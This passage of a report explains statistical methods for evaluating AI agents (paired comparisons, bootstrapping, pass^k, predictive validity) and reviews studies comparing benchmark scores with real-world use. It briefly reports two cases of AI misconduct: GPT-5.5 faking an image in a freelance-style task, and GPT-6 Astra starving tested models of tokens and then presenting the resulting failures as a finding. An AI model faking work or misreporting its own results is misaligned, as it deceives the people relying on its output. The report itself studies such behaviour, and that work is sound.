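Here N is the total number of results. To get D_c, we subtract the overall average from each result in sequence c and add up the differences. If a sequence's results mostly fall on the same side of the average, D_c is large and so is the error.

### Comparing two systems on the same sequences

Two systems that work on the same sequences share the luck of which ones the designers chose. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each sequence. Here are the numbers of correct answers out of seven in a very small example:

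| Sequence | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **2.75** | **0.75** |

If we treat the two columns of scores as unrelated, the difference of 0.75 has a standard error of 1.6, because the sequences vary so much in difficulty. If we pair the scores by sequence and use the four differences, the standard error is only 0.25. Pairing works best when both systems also get the problems in the same order.

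Testers can also find the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the results they already have:

1. Draw as many sequences as the test contains, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each sequence drawn, keep every result of both systems, including all repeated runs.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems.
4. Do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

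*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses this procedure to compare agents, but draws single tasks instead of sequences. Drawing individual results from within sequences would make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly draws whole questions, because its paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, but it helps with metrics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as *EvaLearn*'s longest streak.

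Pairing and repeated runs work well together. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found the same pattern in most of the benchmarks he studied. The same questions are hard for similar models, so pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, and most of what remains comes from randomness between runs.

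### Which ranks the data separate

Continual Learning Bench ranks systems by normalized reward. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context ranks first at 22.3% ± 4.1. The table compares it with the next four systems, treating their runs as independent.

| Rank | System | Gap to first place | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 2.2 points | −7.8 to 12.2 |
| 3 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | −4.9 to 11.5 |
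| 4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 7.2 | −0.4 to 14.8 |
| 5 | Plain context, Opus 4.7 | 12.1 | 6.1 to 18.1 |

The data are enough to distinguish first place from fifth, but not from second, third or fourth. The top two systems each earned the higher reward on three of the six tasks. If the 2.2-point gap between them stayed the same, confirming it would take about 100 runs of each system and cost roughly $5,000 in total.

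Even then, the result would apply only to these six tasks. The published interval for the top system's gain, 25.4% ± 3.6, reflects variation between runs. The system's gains on the individual tasks range from 3% to 71%. If we treat the six tasks as a random sample of possible jobs, the interval widens to about ±25 points. This figure is rough because the designers didn't choose the tasks at random, but it suggests that new tasks would add far more information than new runs.

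A ranking also involves many comparisons. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so about three pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the systems were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models and concludes that a ranking needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Code's lead of 8.8 points over Opus 4.7 with plain context is barely significant by itself and would not be significant after such a correction. Yen and colleagues call their own rankings, which are based on 28 to 30 tasks, descriptive.

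### The chance that every run succeeds

An average can be precise and still hide whether a system is dependable. *τ-bench* (2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If c of a task's n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs gets 56/252, or 22%, for pass^5. Raising its 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average.

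Two systems with the same average can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of solving each task. System B always solves half of the tasks and has an 80% chance of solving each of the others, so its average is also 90%.

| | One run | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| System B | 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |

System B is more useful to a company that can find out which tasks B always gets right, because the company doesn't need to check those tasks, whereas it has to check everything system A does.

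For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. A system with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. A high pass^k therefore means that failures are few and concentrated in certain tasks. The measure applies only to repeated runs of the same task. On eight different tasks picked at random, both systems have a 43% chance of solving all of them.

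The best agent in the original τ-bench study, based on GPT-4o, averaged just over 60% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. This shows more directly which tasks the agent can be trusted to do.

### How consistent agents were in 2026

Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much depends on luck for two models trained to write code:

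| Model | At least one of five runs | One run | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |

If every task were equally hard for Devstral 2, all five runs would succeed only about 10% of the time, so its failures are clearly concentrated in certain tasks. Still, five runs would give mixed results on 27% of tasks for Devstral 2 and 37% for DeepSWE-preview. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, reports scores two to three times as high for solving a task at least once in three runs as for solving it all three times.

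*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times. The paper's overall reliability score combines an agent's consistency between runs, its robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over the period, accuracy rose much more than this score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

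Part of that contrast comes from how they measure consistency. For a task on which a share p of the runs succeed, the score is

(2p − 1)²

Agents that always fail and agents that always succeed both get a perfect consistency score of 1. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its consistency stays at 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably wanted a measure that is independent of accuracy, but a customer would call the improved agent more reliable. This way of scoring consistency may also help explain why small models often scored as well on it as large ones. The problem doesn't affect the finding that rephrasing an instruction still changes many models' results.

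*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives newer agents three attempts at each task. It groups its analysis tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the stop tasks, solving each one either all three times or never. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the stop tasks than on the go-ahead tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the opposite. On tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents didn't solve any task all three times. More attempts wouldn't help much there, because the agents keep failing the same tasks.

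Training can make a model more dependable without letting it solve new kinds of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. Its average success rose in all five types of business, by 4 to 15 points. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs hardly changed, so it seems to have improved mostly at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Its success rate also fell on 126 of the tasks, which the averages don't show.

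### More sequences or more repeats

Suppose the new programmer's company wants to compare two agents on sequences of seven requests, and a difference of 5 percentage points would change its choice. Running both agents once on a sequence costs $10. The company first runs both agents several times on each of a few dozen sequences to estimate two variances. In this paired comparison, B is the variance between sequences in the true difference between the agents, and W is the variance that randomness adds to that difference in a single run. Say B is 0.02 and W is 0.06.

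Miller's formula gives the number of sequences needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × (B + W/K) / δ²

| Runs per sequence | Sequences needed | Cost if the sequences exist | Cost if each takes $200 to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | $2,520 | $52,920 |
| 2 | 157 | $3,140 | $34,540 |
| 4 | 110 | $4,400 | $26,400 |
| 8 | 87 | $6,960 | $24,360 |
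| 16 | 75 | $12,000 | $27,000 |

If the company already has enough sequences, for instance from its records of past requests, it should use 252 of them and run each once. If it has to write them, repeats are the cheaper way to gain precision, up to a point. The best number of runs per sequence is

K = √[(W × cost of writing a sequence) / (B × cost of running it)]

which is 7.7 here, so the company should write 87 sequences and run each eight times. With fewer than 63 sequences, it can't reach its target however often it repeats them. It could then write more or settle for detecting a larger difference. A 10-point difference needs only a quarter as many sequences.

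A company that cares about consistency has to repeat its runs even when sequences cost nothing, because estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each sequence.

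## What the scores predict about real use

Suppose one agent scores 5 points higher than the other on the company's 252 sequences. The company has measured that difference well, but it still doesn't know whether the better agent will save its programmers time next year. *Predictive validity* is how well a score taken now forecasts an outcome that matters later. Employers check the predictive validity of hiring tests by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job.

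An interactive test resembles real work more closely than an exam does. This is a reason to expect it to predict performance in real use better, but only results from later use can confirm its predictions.

### What a valid score would forecast

A score can predict how well a system will do or which of several systems will do best. Suppose three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% on a test and then complete 40%, 35% and 30% of a company's requests. The test ranks the agents correctly but overstates their success rates by a factor of two. A company could use these scores to choose among the three agents, but it would expect too much of them if it used the scores to decide whether to use AI at all.

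To show that interactive scores predict performance in real use better than exam scores do, researchers need both kinds of score for the same systems, taken before anyone uses the systems. They also need a later outcome that doesn't depend on either test, and enough systems to rule out luck. Each study so far supplies only part of this.

### Medical advice with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right kind of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario's symptoms.

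Each participant read a scenario, chose a kind of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used their normal methods at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

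| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the people with models did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

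Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. When people described the symptoms, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details at first, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random.

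Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The simulated users overstated people's success at naming conditions by at least 26 points, compared with at least 60 for the models alone, but they were no closer than the models alone on the choice of care. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right care or all chose wrongly. When simulated users did 10 points better at choosing care in a scenario, people did only 2 to 3 points better, and there was no relationship between their scores for naming conditions.

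These comparisons concern which scenarios people find hard. They can't show whether a test with simulated users would rank models correctly, because three models are too few and people got similar results with all of them. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. A newer model may be better at asking for symptoms a user forgot to mention, but a licensing exam doesn't test that ability because each question already contains the symptoms.

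### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

METR's 2025 trial found a similar gap in programming. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Yet the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

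METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now worked about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the estimates are likely too low. METR decided to change the design because fewer and fewer developers would agree to work without AI.

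Benchmarks can overstate an agent's usefulness, partly because their tests check less than a colleague would. To measure this, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches from three SWE-bench projects. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each patch.

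The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points lower without it. The published numbers imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

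Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did, but its code quality was substantially worse. The test results didn't show this difference either, though a buyer would care about it.

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores may have grown over time, since the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the models that led at their release were included.

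Each model in METR's study had one chance to submit its code, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. A model that uses feedback well might have fixed many of the style problems in a second round, but the study can't show whether these models' skill at revising would have changed the result.

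The review also shows that interaction alone doesn't make a test valid. Agents on SWE-bench already work through many steps, reading files and running code, but the benchmark lacked a grader with a maintainer's standards. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write them to check one particular change. The original issues often came out of long discussions, so the description an agent receives may leave out something the tests require. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers accepted.

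### Newer models on paid work

Better models have narrowed some of these gaps. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks built from professional work outside programming.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% |
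| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, such as animations | 29 hours | 4% |

On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts compare the AI's work with a person's, and the score is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is at least as good. All three benchmarks gave the agent one set of instructions and accepted one set of results. Brand and Burnham expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness, but mainly for separate tasks that people can hand over. They note that in most jobs people find out what is wanted through conversation.

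The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The test also changed over that time. Agents now have up to 24 hours of computing per project and over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticizes the work before the first revises it. Some of the rise may therefore come from feedback and better tools, and the two scores don't separate these effects from improvement in the models.

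People still have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an image that GPT-5.5 faked. A grader could detect the fake only by opening the 3D project and inspecting its shapes, so an AI judge that can't operate the software reliably would miss it.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed checking from time to time how well AI does tasks that people do regularly. The models failed every task in that first attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported on a larger version with 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning experiments. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task without human help.

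Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the rubric items. A human employee who handed in this work would have had to redo or revise all of it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that six models, including the two newest leaders, still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. This is partly because the test drops tasks that AI can do, which leaves the ones it fails. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

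### Would a general index do as well?

The two models that failed to meet the standard in November also top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index could still rank models in the right order even if the best ones fall short of the standard, so this result doesn't prove that it is useless for predicting work, as is sometimes claimed. A general index may be hard to beat for ranking models.

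The index rests on a simple model. Each AI system has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits these numbers to all the published scores at once. This works well because systems that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Statisticians call the variation that the scores share a *common factor*.

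Differences between subjects are small compared with the general trend. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch AI finds that the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 3-point lead equals less than three months of progress.

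Scores on interactive tests have followed the same trend. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose as sharply over a similar period. If scores on every test rise with general capability, a company could look up the index for free instead of paying for an expensive test.

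The value of the second test depends on how closely it follows the first. Say the index has a correlation of r₁ with later results at work, the interactive score has a correlation of r₂, and the two scores have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation in the results:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose both r₁ and r₂ are 0.7. The index alone then explains 49% of the variation.

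| Correlation between the two scores | Explained by both together | Added by the interactive score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52% | 3 points |
| 0.7 | 58% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 16 points |

With a correlation of 0.9, the interactive score is a good predictor that tells the company almost nothing new.

This argument has a weakness. The common factor looks strongest when the data include both weak old models and strong new ones, but a buyer chooses among current models, whose scores are close together. In October 2026, five leading models had index scores between 166 and 169, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Scores spread evenly over two years of progress would have a standard deviation of about 8. If the index had a correlation of 0.9 with results at work across those two years, the same relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.36 among the five. Epoch AI's estimates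 for Astra and Fable 5.1 also moved by 2 or 3 points between two of its reports, about as much as the leading models differ from each other.

The common factor also misses some differences between models. In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham (2025) found a second, weaker pattern that separates models good at agent tasks from those good at mathematics and images. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models did well on agent tasks and less well on mathematics and images. A single score hides this difference, which would matter to a buyer who needs an agent.

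### Whether skill with feedback is separate

An interactive test would add the most information if using feedback were a separate skill. The retry experiments by Yen and colleagues and by Cupiał and colleagues offer some evidence that it is, since improvement with feedback did not closely follow either improvement from independent attempts or skill on the first try. But the samples were small, with 26 overlapping pairs of model and benchmark in one study and 13 models in the other, and neither study tracked the models in real use.

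Noise can also make an improvement look like a separate skill. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between systems. If two scores have the same reliability, the reliability of the difference between them is

(reliability − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the scores. Suppose the first-attempt score and the final score each have a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8. The improvement then has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of its variation is noise. It would have a weak correlation with any other measure, even if using feedback and general capability were closely related. A forecast should therefore use the final score itself alongside the first-attempt score, and the improvement needs many more problems before it can support a ranking.

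### A study that would decide the matter

A company that runs a coding service, with many business customers, could compare the two kinds of score directly:

1. It chooses 40 systems, each a model with a harness, and records their scores on the general index.
2. Before any customer uses them, it gives each system a single-question test and an interactive test on the same kind of work. It spends the same amount on both tests.
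3. It fixes the outcome in advance, for example the share of requests for which the customer accepts the code and still uses it three months later. It also records how much time people spend on each request.
4. It assigns incoming requests to systems at random, without telling customers which system they have. A random share of requests goes to people working without AI.
5. It uses half of the systems to work out how the scores relate to the outcome, then forecasts the results of the other half.

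The random assignment matters because skilled teams might otherwise choose the best systems, and the effect of their skill would then be mistaken for the effect of the systems. Comparing the results with requests done without AI shows whether using any of the systems is worthwhile. In the medical study, a similar comparison showed that people with models did no better than people without them.

Measuring how well a score predicts real use takes at least about 40 systems. If the measured correlation between score and outcome is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval with 12 systems runs from 0.04 to 0.87, which is nearly useless. With 40 systems, it runs from 0.36 to 0.77. Several harnesses around one model count as fewer systems than the same number of separate models, just as several results from one sequence count as fewer than the same number from separate sequences.

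Each system also needs enough requests to measure its success rate precisely. With 400 requests and a success rate around 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If the systems' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, 80% of the variance in the measured rates comes from real differences between systems. The study would need 16,000 requests in total, which is a lot for a laboratory but not for a popular coding tool, since researchers have already analyzed larger collections of sessions.

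The company would then compare the errors of forecasts made from the index alone, the index plus the single-question score, and the index plus the interactive score. Suppose the index alone misses the true success rate by 6 points on average. If adding the interactive score cuts this error to 4 points and adding the single-question score cuts it only to 5.8, interactive testing is worth paying for. If both cut it to 5.8, the objection is right and interactive testing isn't worth the money.

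The 40 systems will probably be out of date before the three months are over. This matters less because the study is judging the tests, not the systems. But developers may train new models on tasks like those in the test, and its scores could then stop predicting anything. The company should put the older systems in the first half and the newer ones in the second, because buyers will always use the test on models newer than the ones it was validated on.
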